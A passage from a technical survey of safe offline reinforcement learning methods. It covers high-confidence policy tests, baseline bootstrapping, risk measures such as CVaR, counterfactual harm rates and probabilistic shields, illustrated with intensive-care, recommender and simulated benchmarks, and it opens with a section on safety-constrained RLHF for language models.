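*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues, 2025) applies the procedure to language models. The policy is the language model, which gives a probability to each possible response to a prompt. Two other models, trained on people's comparisons of responses, score how helpful and how harmful a response is. The average harm score must stay below a limit.

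Testing is much easier here than in a hospital because developers can score the candidate's answers to held-out prompts before any user sees them. The test therefore needs no importance weights. To make a pass more likely, training enforces a stricter limit than the test does. It adds twice the margin that the test will need, plus four times the corresponding margin for a training batch, to the average harm score.

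In 30 trials with the smallest model (1.5 billion parameters), the method never returned a model that broke the limit. If the trials were independent, that would be just enough to put the failure rate below the allowed 10% with 95% confidence, but they were resamples of one dataset. Every candidate also passed the test, so the experiment doesn't show that the test would catch a bad one.

A second experiment used a 3-billion-parameter model, with 72,000 samples for training and 4,000 for the test. The new method met all five limits tried, while Safe RLHF, an earlier method with no test, did not meet the two strictest. Chittepu and colleagues ran only one trial at each limit, which they say cannot establish a failure rate.

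The guarantee covers only the harm model's average score, so it depends on how accurate that model is, and a low average can still include some very harmful responses. It also assumes that prompts after release resemble those in the test, which fails when users rephrase requests to get around refusals.

### Changing only what the records support

A test of this kind judges a policy as a whole. If a candidate combines a well-supported change for common patients with a reckless one for rare patients, the hospital has to accept both or refuse both. Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes (2017), in *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping*, or SPIBB, decide separately for each action in each state. Let $N(s,a)$ be the number of times the records contain action $a$ in state $s$. Where that number is below a threshold $N_{\min}$, the new policy must copy the baseline:

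$$\pi(a \mid s) = \pi_b(a \mid s) \quad \text{if } N(s,a) < N_{\min}.$$

In each state, the algorithm assigns the remaining probability to the well-recorded action with the highest estimated return. It then re-estimates the returns under the new policy and repeats the update until the policy stops changing.

Suppose 200 recorded patients were in the same state, there is one decision to make, and the threshold is 20.

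| Dose | Records | Clinicians' probability | Estimated survival | Ordinary learner | SPIBB | Soft version |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 100 | 0.50 | 60% | 0 | 0 | 0.26 |
| Low | 60 | 0.30 | 66% | 0 | 0.95 | 0.30 |
| Medium | 30 | 0.15 | 63% | 0 | 0 | 0.15 |
| High | 10 | 0.05 | 80% | 1 | 0.05 | 0.29 |

The ordinary learner gives everyone the high dose because eight of the ten patients who received it survived. SPIBB keeps the high dose at the current 5% of patients and moves everyone else to the low dose, for an estimated gain of 3.5 percentage points in survival over current practice. That gain doesn't depend on the high dose's 80% survival rate, because its effect is the same under both policies and cancels out.

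With the same threshold, only about one in eight combinations of state and dose in ICU-Sepsis would be open to change. Nadjahi, Laroche and Tachet des Combes (2019), in *Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping*, consider the all-or-nothing rule too conservative. They give each state an error budget $\epsilon$ instead:

$$\sum_a e(s,a)\,\big|\pi(a \mid s) - \pi_b(a \mid s)\big| \le \epsilon,$$

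where $e(s,a)$ is larger for actions with fewer records. The last column of the table takes $e = 1/\sqrt{N}$ and $\epsilon = 0.1$ for illustration. The soft version moves 24% of patients from no drug to the high dose. Its estimated gain is 4.8 points, more than SPIBB's, but all of it rests on ten patients. If the high dose is really no better than none, the gain is zero.

SPIBB has a guarantee of its own. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the new policy is worse than the baseline by no more than

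$$\zeta = \frac{4V_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{2}{N_{\min}}\ln\frac{2\,|S|\,|A|\,2^{|S|}}{\delta}} \;-\; \big(\hat J(\pi) - \hat J(\pi_b)\big),$$

where $V_{\max}$ is the largest possible return and $\hat J$ is a policy's value in a model estimated from the records. For long treatments this is a real advantage over importance sampling, whose data needs can grow exponentially with the number of decisions. The price is that the guarantee needs a finite set of states and the Markov assumption. The numbers are also hopeless for a hospital. With 750 states, 25 actions, $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\delta = 0.05$, the first term falls to a tenth of $V_{\max}$ only when the threshold is about 17 billion records. In practice, users pick a far smaller threshold and rely on experiments.

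In those experiments, Laroche and colleagues generated 100,000 datasets for each of several small simulated problems. SPIBB did better than the alternatives both on average and in the worst 1% of runs. Two of the competing methods depended on a safety test that rejected their policies every time, so Laroche and colleagues reported how the policies performed without the test. For the method with an importance-sampling test, the best setting they found was $\delta = 0.9$, which allows a 90% chance of error and so provides little assurance of safety.

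SPIBB requires the baseline policy's action probabilities, which aren't known when the baseline is what clinicians do. *Safe Policy Improvement with an Estimated Baseline Policy* (2019) proves similar bounds when analysts estimate the baseline from the records, again for finite sets of states.

### Several objectives at once

With a single reward, a gain in survival can hide an increase in some other harm. Satija, Pineau and colleagues (2021), in *Multi-Objective SPIBB*, let the user weight several rewards but require the new policy to be no worse than the baseline on each. In every state $s$ and for every reward $k$, the policy must satisfy

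$$\sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\, A_k(s,a) \ge 0,$$

where $A_k(s,a)$ is the estimated advantage of action $a$, meaning how much better it is than what the baseline would do in that state. The policy must also stay within the soft version's error budget. With one reward, maximisation makes the first condition automatic. With two, a large gain in one could otherwise pay for a loss in the other.

They tested the method on 100 random grids in which an agent has to reach a goal while avoiding pits. Maximising the weighted sum alone often made one of the two outcomes worse than the baseline, even with more data. The new method kept such failures below the allowed 10%, and so did a multi-objective version of the importance-sampling test. After tuning, the new method found larger improvements from the same data. This success is again mostly empirical, because with the discount of 0.99 used here, even the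 smallest error budget they tried, 0.01, formally allows a loss as large as the largest possible return.

The sepsis experiment used the records of 20,954 intensive care patients, grouped into 750 states, with 25 combinations of fluid and vasopressor doses. The first reward is 100 for survival and −100 for death. The second is −10 for each treatment that appears fewer than ten times in the training records for that state. The table gives doubly robust estimates, averaged over ten random splits of the patients. The second reward's sign is reversed in the table, so lower is better for that reward.

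| Policy | Survival return, weight on survival only | Rare treatments | Survival return, equal weights | Rare treatments |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clinicians | 64.78 | 13.58 | 64.78 | 13.58 |
| Weighted sum only | 97.68 | 27.64 | 87.17 | 2.41 |
| With the advantage condition | 91.62 | 15.18 | 86.77 | 2.53 |
| Multi-objective SPIBB | 66.11 | 13.42 | 86.77 | 2.53 |
| Importance-sampling test | 65.95 | 13.37 | 86.37 | 2.58 |

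When only survival counts, the first two learned policies use rare treatments more than clinicians do and break the second requirement. Multi-objective SPIBB meets both requirements but hardly improves survival. The importance-sampling test probably fell back to the clinicians' policy, because its survival return doesn't vary between splits and equals a figure that Satija and colleagues give elsewhere for the clinicians.

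With equal weights, all four methods look far better than the clinicians. But the third and fourth rows are identical, so the error budget apparently had no effect, and the improvement comes from penalising rare treatments. The improvement is also suspiciously large. If we ignore the discount, a return of 86.77 means that about 93% of patients survive, compared with 82% for the clinicians. Satija and colleagues warn against taking the results to mean that the policies are ready for intensive care.

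The recommended doses are easier to interpret. In 722 of the 750 states, clinicians most often gave no vasopressor. A policy trained only for survival recommended the drug in 562 of those 722 states, including 295 at a high dose. The equal-weights policy recommended it in 93, including 47 at a high dose. This is much closer to what doctors do, but nobody knows whether giving the drug in those 93 states would help.

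Satija and colleagues' method, which keeps rare treatments in the data but penalises them, reached an estimated survival return of 86.75. When they tried the simpler fix of deleting treatments below a cut-off of 100 uses, the ordinary learner's estimated return fell to 11.26.

### Choosing and testing on the same records

Splitting the data is especially wasteful when effects are small and there are many candidates, because the policy that looks best in one half often looks mediocre in the other. *SNPL* (Cho, Pop and colleagues, 2025) uses all the records both to choose a policy and to test it. It limits how much any one record can affect the choice, so that the choice cannot adapt much to chance patterns in the data. A randomised selection method is $\epsilon$-stable if replacing one record changes the probability of any result by at most a factor of $e^{\epsilon}$. The idea comes from differential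 privacy, which uses it to hide whether a given person is in a dataset.

SNPL computes a lower bound for each candidate, adds random noise to the bound and to the passing threshold, and keeps the first few candidates that pass. It then recomputes their bounds without noise, at a slightly stricter error level, and returns the one with the best estimated result among those that still pass. If none passes, it returns the baseline. With the settings used in the experiments, an allowed error of 10% becomes about 8%, and the final bounds have to cover ten policies instead of thousands.

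In the main experiment, a policy decides which users get text messages from a large technology company. It must not reduce the number of users who stay or raise the cost of messages by more than half. Cho and colleagues had 2,949 candidate policies and about 13,000 records for choosing among them, and they drew samples from these records 300 times. With 12,000 records per sample and bounds valid at any sample size, SNPL released a new policy in 99.3% of runs. Methods that split the data or corrected for all 2,949 candidates did so in at most 34%. SNPL released no policy that broke a limit.

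This is the best reply so far to the complaint that safe tests refuse too much, but it applies to a particular kind of problem. On synthetic data with stronger effects and 2,500 candidates, SNPL released a policy in only 20% of runs, compared with 54% for the Bonferroni correction and 51% for a split that used a quarter of the data for selection. Each case also involves a single decision, with known probabilities of treatment. The company still split its data, since it had used most of its 1.2 million records to construct the 2,949 candidates and could not reuse those records for the guarantee.

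The same experiment shows that a test relying on large-sample bounds can pass policies that break a limit when there are too few records. With 500 records or fewer, and three-quarters of them used for selection, up to 44% of the policies that passed an ordinary split test broke a limit. That figure is not directly comparable with the 10% allowance, which applies to all runs, including refusals.

### Letting the bound guide the training

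Kiyohara, Narita and colleagues (2025), in *Safely Exploring Novel Actions in Recommender Systems via Deployment-Efficient Policy Learning*, study services that want to show users new films or songs. The records contain no reactions to new items, so ordinary learning methods have to estimate the value of these items without data on them. Their method, Safe OPG, trains a new policy on half of the records and uses the other half to check a lower bound on the policy's value after every update. If the bound is below 95% of the existing policy's value, training puts more weight on imitating recorded successes.

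The repeated checks weaken the guarantee, because the bound is valid only if the policy is independent of the second half, and that half now influences the policy at every step. No third part is held out for a final test. Even so, Safe OPG never broke the limit in simulations based on film ratings, with 30 runs for each of seven existing policies. One reason is that importance sampling treats new items as bringing no reward, so a policy that shows many of them gets a low bound. For the same reason, Safe OPG hardly recommended new films, even when the existing policy was worse than random choice.

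To allow more exploration, Kiyohara and colleagues release policies in several rounds and require only that the average performance over all rounds so far stays above the limit. If the first four policies each beat the limit by 5%, the fifth may fall 20% below it. A streaming service may accept this, but in a hospital it would allow harm to later patients because earlier patients had done well.

On a second dataset, where the task was to match labels to encyclopaedia articles, two ordinary learners broke the limit in all 30 runs, while the new method with one round never did. With five rounds, the new method showed more new items, but it broke the limit in 2 of 30 runs when the existing policy was already good. In that case, a simple rule that followed the existing policy 95% of the time and otherwise picked a random new item never broke the limit. New items made up 5% of its recommendations,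 compared with 2.4% for the five-round method.

Kang and colleagues make the lower bound itself the goal of training in their work on bus routes with optional detours. Their method, Hi-CoLA, creates many versions of the existing policy by making small random changes to its parameters, and computes a 90% lower bound for each version from the same recorded trips. It trains a neural network to predict the bound from the parameters. It then adjusts the parameters to raise the predicted bound, and stops when the policy has moved too far from the existing one.

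In a simulation with five fixed and four optional stops, Hi-CoLA raised average ridership in the worst 5% of cases from 57.1 to 63.5 passengers an hour. Daedalus, a 2015 method that repeatedly applies a held-out test, reached 57.5. When the starting policy took detours at random, Hi-CoLA raised the figure from 53.6 to 63.4, and Daedalus raised it to 56.3. Kang and colleagues also simulated a real route through a Chicago medical district, where performance rose steadily during training.

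The higher ridership comes with a weaker guarantee. The 90% bound is valid for a policy chosen without regard to the recorded trips, but Hi-CoLA searches for parameters that do well on those same trips. The network's predictions can also be wrong, and the search will tend to favor parameters for which they are too high. A single test of the finished policy on trips not used in the search would restore the guarantee, but Kang and colleagues don't describe one. They propose to deploy the policy and use the new data for the next round, so a mistake would affect passengers before it was detected.

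### When current practice is itself harmful

Most of these methods guarantee only that a new policy will be no worse than the old one. If clinicians routinely give too much of a drug, a candidate that does the same will pass. SPIBB can even preserve a bad practice by design, because it copies any rarely recorded action at the clinicians' rate, however bad the results look. Laroche and colleagues offer a variant that can reduce the use of such actions but never increase it. This variant lacks the formal guarantee, but it was both safer and more effective in most of their experiments.

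Another option is to test a policy against a fixed limit. In *Safe Policy Improvement in Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, Berducci and Grosu (2022) let the user set the highest acceptable expected cost for each safety requirement. The cost is 1 when a policy breaks the requirement and 0 otherwise, so the limit is roughly the highest acceptable probability of failure. In their example, a cart has to carry a balanced pole beneath a hanging obstacle without the pole falling or hitting the obstacle. Satija and colleagues note that multi-objective SPIBB can also guarantee that a policy stays within a fixed limit if the estimated improvement is large enough, and can otherwise return "No Solution Found".

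A fixed limit stops a candidate from being released if the test cannot show it to be acceptable, but it doesn't make the fallback acceptable. Chittepu and colleagues assume that a refusal is safe and suggest that developers might then go back to an earlier model. But the earlier model can be a poor option. In their own evaluation on 100 new prompts, GPT-4, acting as judge, rated the newly trained model's answer less harmful than the earlier model's 85 times and more harmful 7 times. If the new model had narrowly failed its test, going back to the earlier one would still have satisfied the guarantee.

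## Measuring rare and severe outcomes instead of averages

Suppose policy A gives every patient an outcome of 0.80, while policy B gives 95% of patients 0.84 and the other 5% only 0.04. Both average 0.80, so a test on the mean can't distinguish them, however many records it uses. Conditional value at risk (CVaR) distinguishes them by averaging only the worst cases. Over the worst 5%, it is 0.80 for A and 0.04 for B.

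The answer depends on the share of patients included. Over the worst 10%, B's CVaR is 0.44, because half of those patients did well. Quantiles can change even more abruptly. B's 5% quantile, the value at or below which 5% of patients' outcomes fall, is 0.04, but its 6% quantile is 0.84.

CVaR also needs an outcome with more than two levels. If the only outcome is survival and more than 5% of patients die under every policy, everyone in the worst 5% dies and CVaR is zero for all policies. In ICU-Sepsis, about 22% of patients die under the clinicians' policy, so CVaR could not distinguish between realistic candidate policies. A hospital would have to use a graded outcome, such as hours of dangerously low blood pressure.

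### Estimating the whole distribution

Ordinary importance sampling corrects only the average return. Chandak, Niekum and colleagues (2021), in *Universal Off-Policy Evaluation*, apply the same weights to the entire distribution. Let $F(\nu)$ be the share of patients whose return under the candidate would be at most $\nu$. Their estimate is

$$\hat F(\nu) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\,\mathbf{1}\{G_i \le \nu\},$$

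where the last factor is 1 if the recorded return is at most $\nu$ and 0 otherwise. Analysts can then calculate quantiles, the variance or CVaR from $\hat F$.

In the two-dose example, a patient with two high doses has weight 16, so with 1,000 records, one disaster among these patients adds 1.6 percentage points to the estimated disaster rate. Suppose disasters follow 5% of double high doses and never happen otherwise. The candidate policy would then cause disasters in 3.2% of its patients, but the 1,000 records would contain only two disasters on average. There is a 14% chance that they contain none, in which case the estimate is zero.

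The estimate therefore needs a margin of error, which Chandak and colleagues provide as a band around the whole curve:

1. Pick several outcome levels $\kappa_1, \dots, \kappa_K$.
2. At each level, compute a lower and an upper bound on $F(\kappa)$. The average of $w\,\mathbf{1}\{G \le \kappa\}$ is $F(\kappa)$, so the capped bound of 2015 works here. Each level gets a share of the failure probability $\delta$.
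3. Fill in the gaps between levels, using the fact that $F$ can never decrease.
4. For each measure of interest, find the curve inside the band that makes it as bad as possible.

For CVaR, that curve is the upper edge of the band, which puts as many patients at low outcomes as the band allows. All the bounds come from the same band, so they all hold simultaneously with probability at least $1-\delta$. A hospital can therefore examine the mean, the median and several tail measures without a further correction for checking several measures.

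Chandak and colleagues tested the method on a diabetes simulator, a recommendation problem and a grid world. Its bounds on the mean were competitive with the 2015 bound, and its bounds on the variance often needed a tenth as much data as those of an earlier specialised method. Bounds on the variance and CVaR took more data to tighten than bounds on the median. A bootstrap version of the method gave much tighter bounds, but they were only approximate.

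The method has the same limitations as importance sampling. If the records lack a treatment that the candidate policy would give, $\hat F$ leaves out the patients who would receive it, which makes bad outcomes look rarer than they are. The upper edge of the band therefore needs the same mirroring as an upper bound on harm.

### How few records describe the tail

The 1,000 records in the two-dose example have an effective sample size of about 95, which leaves about five records for the worst 5%. If the worst outcomes all follow two high doses, the number is closer to three, because three patients with weight 16 make up 4.8% of the total weight.

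A sample with no bad outcomes can still provide little information about the tail. Suppose 95 equally weighted patients all had an outcome of 0.80. We could conclude with 95% confidence only that at most 3.1% of patients would do worse. If those 3.1% all had an outcome of zero, the mean would still be 0.78, but CVaR over the worst 5% would be 0.30. Raising this lower bound on CVaR to 0.72 would take about 600 equally weighted patients, or roughly 6,300 records in the two-dose example.

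Tail bounds are also sensitive to changes in conditions. To allow for a shift between recorded and future patients, Chandak and colleagues widen the band by $\epsilon$, the most that $F$ could change at any point. If outcomes range from 0 to 1, a shift of 0.05 lowers the bound on the mean by at most 0.05. But the same shift could give 5% of patients the worst possible outcome, so the bound on CVaR over the worst 5% drops to zero.

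### A range for the next patient

A doctor may want to know what could happen to the patient in front of her, rather than to the average patient. A prediction interval is a range that should contain the next individual's return with a chosen probability, such as 90%. Unlike a bound on the mean, it doesn't shrink to a point as records accumulate, because patients differ.

Gan, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond the Horizon*, build such intervals for a candidate policy from another policy's records. They use part of the data to train a model of the return distribution, which also gives a predicted average $\hat v(s)$ for each state. They use the rest to measure how wrong the predictions are. Since a record may end before all the rewards have arrived, they complete it with the model:

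$$\tilde G_t = \sum_{h=0}^{k-1}\gamma^h r_{t+h} + \gamma^k\,\tilde G(s_{t+k}),$$

where $\tilde G(s_{t+k})$ is a random draw from the model's distribution for the state reached after $k$ steps. The error is $|\tilde G_t - \hat v(s_t)|$. They then resample the recorded segments in proportion to their importance weights, so that the sample resembles what the candidate would produce, and find the value $q$ that 90% of the errors do not exceed. The interval for a new patient is $\hat v(s) \pm q$. They repeat the resampling many times and combine the intervals.

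The weights multiply only $k$ probability ratios instead of one for every decision, which keeps them manageable but makes the method rely more on the model. The guarantee holds only in the limit of many calibration records, and even then the interval may miss more often than intended if the weights or the model have errors. The part of this excess due to model error shrinks in proportion to $\sqrt{\gamma^k}$. Going from one observed step to five reduces it by 36% when $\gamma = 0.8$, but by only 2% when $\gamma = 0.99$.

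The table gives results, averaged over 100 runs, for a simulated two-state process with a target of 90%. Each reward has a standard deviation of 1.

| Observed steps $k$ | Returns inside the interval | Average length |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 87% | 7.57 |
| 2 | 91% | 8.13 |
| 3 | 92% | 8.47 |
| 5 | 93% | 8.90 |
| 8 | 94% | 9.26 |

Gan and colleagues recommend two or three steps. The correction matters because intervals taken directly from the model's quantiles contained the return too rarely. However, this was an easy test because the two policies differed by only 0.1 in each probability. That gives a mean squared ratio of about 1.05 per decision, compared with 3.25 in the two-dose example.

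A prediction interval can also miss exactly the patients who matter most. For policy B, the single value 0.84 is a valid 90% interval, since 95% of patients get that outcome. A 99% interval would have to include the bad outcomes, but ordinary conformal prediction needs at least 99 equally weighted cases to produce a finite one, slightly more than the two-dose records provide. The 90% is also an average over patients, so a small group could fall outside its intervals nearly every time. (Conformal policy control uses similar calibration for a different purpose, to restrict a policy's actions.)

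### Learning to improve the worst cases

A policy can also be trained to do well in its worst cases. The learner predicts a distribution of returns for each action, usually as a list of quantiles, and favours actions whose worst returns are highest. *Risk-Averse Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) uses only recorded data to train one network to predict the distribution and another to choose actions that maximise its CVaR.

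The paper connects risk aversion with robustness. CVaR over the worst 5% equals the lowest average outcome that changing the mix of cases could produce, provided no case becomes more than 20 times as common. A policy with a good CVaR therefore still performs well under some changes in who gets treated. This protection doesn't extend to treatments missing from the records.

Most such learners apply CVaR afresh at each decision, to the return still to come. Moghimi and Ku (2025), in *Risk-sensitive Actor-Critic with Static Spectral Risk Measures*, object that this does not, in general, optimise the CVaR of the whole return. Their alternative starts from the formula

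$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha(G) = \max_b\Big\{\, b - \tfrac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max(b - G,\,0)\big]\Big\}.$$

For a fixed threshold $b$, the learner only has to reduce the average amount by which returns fall below $b$. The method trains a policy for the current threshold, resets the threshold to the $\alpha$-quantile of the returns it now predicts from the initial state, and repeats. Whether a patient's return will fall below $b$ depends on the rewards so far, so the policy must use both those rewards and the patient's current state.

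In a simulated trading problem, Moghimi and Ku's method and a step-by-step method had similar CVaR over the worst 20% of runs, but their method had a higher average return when both could explore. The pattern was similar when both learned from fixed records. In another comparison, they changed only how the risk measure was applied, and the step-by-step version was again more conservative. Their convergence proofs cover learning with exploration and finite sets of states, so only experiments support the results from fixed records.

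Wang, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Efficient Risk-Sensitive Offline Reinforcement Learning via Optimized Certainty Equivalents*, do give guarantees for fixed records. Their analysis covers the mean, CVaR, a penalty on variance and entropic risk, which weights bad outcomes exponentially. Their algorithms subtract an uncertainty margin from each estimated value, and the margin is larger where there are fewer records. For the CVaR of the whole return, the gap between the learned policy and the best one is at most of the order of

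$$\frac{H^2}{\alpha}\sqrt{\frac{C^*\,|S|}{K}},$$

plus a small rounding error, where $H$ is the number of decisions, $K$ the number of trajectories and $C^*$ a measure of how well the records cover the best policy. At $\alpha = 0.05$ the bound is 20 times as large as for the mean, so the same guarantee needs 400 times as many records. The real cost may be lower. Simply counting how many records fall in the worst 5% would suggest a factor of about 20. The paper also proves a lower limit on the error of any method, but for CVaR over the worst 5% the formula comes out at zero, so it doesn't settle the matter.

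### Patients who would have done better under current practice

Two policies can have identical outcome distributions and still give individuals very different outcomes. If a new policy helps half of the patients and hurts the other half by the same amount, the two halves may swap places in the distribution, which would leave the mean, the quantiles and CVaR unchanged.

Li, Wu and Shi (2026), in *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning*, define harm by comparing what happens to a patient with what would have happened to the same patient under an alternative. If $Y(a)$ is the outcome after action $a$ and $a'$ is a reference action, the harm rate in state $x$ is

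$$\text{HR}(x; a, a') = \Pr\big(Y(a) < Y(a') \mid x\big).$$

To compare a candidate with current practice, $a'$ is taken to be the action that current practice would choose in that state. The definition covers only the immediate outcome of one decision, so it does not count a patient whose next reading improves but who later dies because of that decision, unless the outcome score accounts for the later risk.

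Li and colleagues illustrate the trade-off with four invented patients who get surgery or medication at each of two points in time. Surgery at both points gives the highest total outcome, 30, but half of the operations leave the patient worse off than medication would have. Surgery at only the first point gives 29 and halves the harm rate.

Nobody can observe the same patient's outcome under both the current policy and a candidate policy. Suppose the candidate lowers deaths from 200 to 180 per 1,000 patients. It may save 20 people and kill nobody, or save 30 and kill 10. In principle, it could save all 200 who would have died and kill 180 others. The death rates are the same in every case, so even a perfect randomised trial that recorded no patient characteristics could not distinguish these cases.

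Li and colleagues therefore have to assume how the two outcomes are related. Besides assuming that the records contain everything that influences both treatment and outcome, they choose a correlation $\rho$ between a patient's two potential outcomes. If both outcomes are normally distributed, the harm rate is

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{r(x,a') - r(x,a)}{\sqrt{\sigma_a^2 + \sigma_{a'}^2 - 2\rho\,\sigma_a\sigma_{a'}}}\right),$$

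where $r$ is the average outcome, $\sigma$ its standard deviation and $\Phi$ the normal distribution function. Suppose a high dose raises the average outcome by 0.1 and both standard deviations are 0.2. The harm rate is then 36% if $\rho = 0$, 31% if $\rho = 0.5$, 13% if $\rho = 0.9$ and zero if $\rho = 1$. No records can show which correlation is right, and Li and colleagues recommend trying a range.

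Their learner subtracts $\beta$ times the estimated harm rate from each recorded outcome and then runs fitted Q-iteration. In a simple simulation with $\beta = 0.1$, average harm fell from 0.126 to 0.070, while the return fell by only 2%. The paper gives $\beta = 0.5$ for its main comparison, but the detailed figures match the run with $\beta = 0.1$. With $\beta = 0.5$, harm fell to 0.043 and the return fell by 26%. Raising $\beta$ to 0.9 reduced the return below that of random choice and did not reduce harm further.

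They also used records of 8,916 synthetic HIV patients over 60 months, with four groups of drug combinations.

| Policy | Estimated outcome | Estimated harm rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Recorded practice | 3.35 | 38% |
| Learned without a harm penalty | 6.06 | 27% |
| Learned with $\beta = 3$ | 5.32 to 5.70 | 12% to 13% |
| Learned with $\beta = 7$ | 4.90 to 5.10 | 6.5% to 7.7% |

The ranges cover correlations of 0, 0.5 and 1. The results look encouraging but have three problems. The reference is one fixed drug group, so these rates don't measure harm compared with current practice. The evaluation weights each month separately, so it scores the policy on the states that recorded practice led to rather than those the policy would lead to. The harm rates in the first two rows don't vary with the correlation, although they depend on it in the formula, so the analysis doesn't show how far the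 comparison would change.

The paper's theorem on harm only limits how far the learned policy's harm can be from that of the best policy for the same penalised objective. If the best policy harms many patients, the learned one may too.

### Which measure to use

Researchers disagree about whether to measure risk over a whole trajectory or at every step. Suppose a patient starts with a score of 1, and each of ten decisions carries an independent 5% chance of losing 0.1. The average final score is 0.95, and CVaR, the average over the worst 5% of patients, is about 0.78. Applying the same CVaR at every step, each time to the risk-adjusted value of the next step, gives zero, which is the score if all ten losses happen, an event with a probability of about one in ten trillion.

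Moghimi and Ku prefer the whole-trajectory measure because it is easier to interpret and less conservative. However, it can make treatment depend on the past in a way that doctors may find hard to accept. The policy becomes more cautious after good results, so two patients in the same condition, with the same prospects, may get different treatments because one did worse earlier. Measuring risk at every step avoids this, and a plan that looks best at the start still looks best later. Wang and colleagues treat the two approaches as complementary.

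The whole-trajectory measure seems better for deciding whether to release the policy, since the hospital is responsible for what happens over a patient's entire stay. Analysts can train the policy step by step and still estimate CVaR over whole stays.

CVaR alone can be a poor guide, however, because it depends only on outcomes in the tail. For example, CVaR over the worst 5% ranks policy A, which gives every patient 0.80, above a policy that gives the worst 5% of patients 0.79 and everyone else a perfect 1. Moghimi and Ku call this problem "Blindness to Success", a term from earlier work, and allow objectives that mix CVaR with the mean. In this example, putting slightly more than 5% of the weight on the mean reverses the ranking. The choice of weight is a value judgement and can't be derived from the records.

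Individual harm also raises the ethical question of whether a death that a new policy causes is worse than one it fails to prevent. Li and colleagues appeal to the medical principle "do no harm", but their measure favours whichever treatment is the reference. If a candidate treatment would save thirty patients and kill ten, adopting it harms ten people, but if it were already standard practice, going back to the old treatment would harm thirty. Since these numbers can't be determined from the records without assuming a correlation, a harm rate is more useful as a range to discuss with clinicians than as a threshold in a safety test.

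## Restricting the policy's actions while it runs

A policy can pass every test of its average return, harm and worst cases and still choose a dangerous action for the next patient. Limiting its actions at each decision can prevent some of these choices. The limits also change the policy, so an evaluation that leaves them out doesn't describe the treatment patients will get.

### Why a shield needs a model

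The simplest shield is a fixed rule, such as a maximum dose, which requires no model. But a dose within the limit may still lead, a few decisions later, to a condition in which every treatment is dangerous. To block such a dose, the designer has to calculate how likely each action is to lead to an unsafe state, which requires the transition probabilities $T(s' \mid s,a)$. Most work on shields assumes that the designer knows these probabilities, at least for the parts of the process that matter for safety.

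When probabilities are uncertain, a shield can be strict or lenient. Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of an action that leads to an unsafe state with a probability between 10% and 30%, when the limit is 20%. A robust shield uses the 30% and blocks the action, while an optimistic one uses the 10% and allows it. Optimism is useful in their setting because the program is still exploring and can't collect data showing that an action is harmless if the shield blocks it, but a hospital that works from fixed records doesn't get this benefit.

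The calculation must also extend far enough into the future. In one of their simulated tasks, a program chooses between a safe road and a more rewarding but risky one, then follows the chosen road for 100 steps. Shields that calculated 75 or fewer steps ahead never blocked the risky road, and 40.1% of episodes were unsafe, the same as with no shield. A shield that calculated 100 steps ahead blocked it. In another task, extending the calculation from 6 steps to 200 cut unsafe episodes from 47.1% to 1.5%, but also cut the average reward from 24.6 to 1.2.

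### Building a shield from records

Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen (2026), in *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, compute a shield from a fixed dataset and combine it with SPIBB, which copies the baseline policy wherever records are scarce. The user names the unsafe states and the target states, and the method has four steps:

1. Estimate each transition probability and put a margin around it. If the records contain action $a$ in state $s$ $N(s,a)$ times, the margin is $\sqrt{\ln(2/\delta_T)/(2N(s,a))}$, where $\delta_T$ is the failure probability $\delta$ divided by the number of possible transitions. With probability at least $1-\delta$, all the true values lie within their intervals.
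2. For each action, calculate the worst-case probability of reaching a target without entering an unsafe state:
$$Q(s,a) = \min_{T \text{ in the intervals}} \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a)\,V(s'), \qquad V(s) = \max_a Q(s,a),$$
where $V$ is 1 in target states and 0 in unsafe ones.
3. Remove every action whose worst-case probability of failure, $1 - Q(s,a)$, is not below a threshold $\theta$. Share its probability under the baseline equally among the remaining actions.
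4. Run SPIBB with this shielded baseline and only the remaining actions.

In the earlier example of 200 patients in the same state, SPIBB kept the probability of the high dose at 5% because only ten patients had received it. If a shield removed that dose, SPIBB would give everyone the low dose.

The margins are wide when there are few records. Suppose the model has 1,000 possible transitions, $\delta$ is 0.1 and $\theta$ is 0.2. Suppose also that an action could lead straight to an unsafe state but never did in the records. Even if its estimated risk is zero, the shield allows it only after about 124 recorded uses. With 21 uses, the minimum for a well-recorded treatment in ICU-Sepsis, the worst-case risk would be 49%.

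The method can still allow an action with few records if that action cannot lead anywhere dangerous. To check this, it relies on knowing the transition graph, which shows which transitions are possible. The graph is very informative in a maze, because a step away from a hole cannot end in the hole. It would be much less informative in intensive care, where a patient may die after any treatment.

Galesloot and colleagues tested the method on four simulated problems. The baselines chose many of their actions at random.

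| Benchmark | Task | States | Threshold $\theta$ | Random share of the baseline |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random MDPs | Reach a goal and avoid five traps | 50 | 0.2 | 50% |
| Wet Chicken | Keep a boat near a waterfall without going over | 26 | 0.2 | 95% |
| Frozen Lake | Cross slippery ice that has holes in it | 64 | 0.2 | 50% |
| Pacman | Cross a maze with two wandering ghosts | about 118,000 | 0.01 | 50% |

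Each experiment was run 1,000 times with fresh data, and returns were averaged over all runs and over the worst ten. With small datasets, shielded SPIBB generally did better than unshielded SPIBB on both measures, and the gain was usually larger in the worst runs. With enough data, the two performed about equally well. In Pacman, the worst ten shielded runs had a higher average return than the unshielded runs did overall, at every dataset size. On Frozen Lake with little data, the shielded policies avoided the holes but never reached the goal.

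These results are encouraging, but part of the improvement probably comes from the extra information in the graph and the list of unsafe states, which ordinary SPIBB doesn't use. Removing bad actions also helps more when the baseline is half random than it would if the baseline were trained clinicians. The main results are average returns rather than failure rates. A policy with a negative average must sometimes enter unsafe states, but one with a positive average may enter them too.

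More data can weaken the shield, because more actions pass the fixed threshold as the intervals narrow. In some benchmarks, the shielded baseline performed worse with larger datasets.

### What a threshold of 0.2 allows

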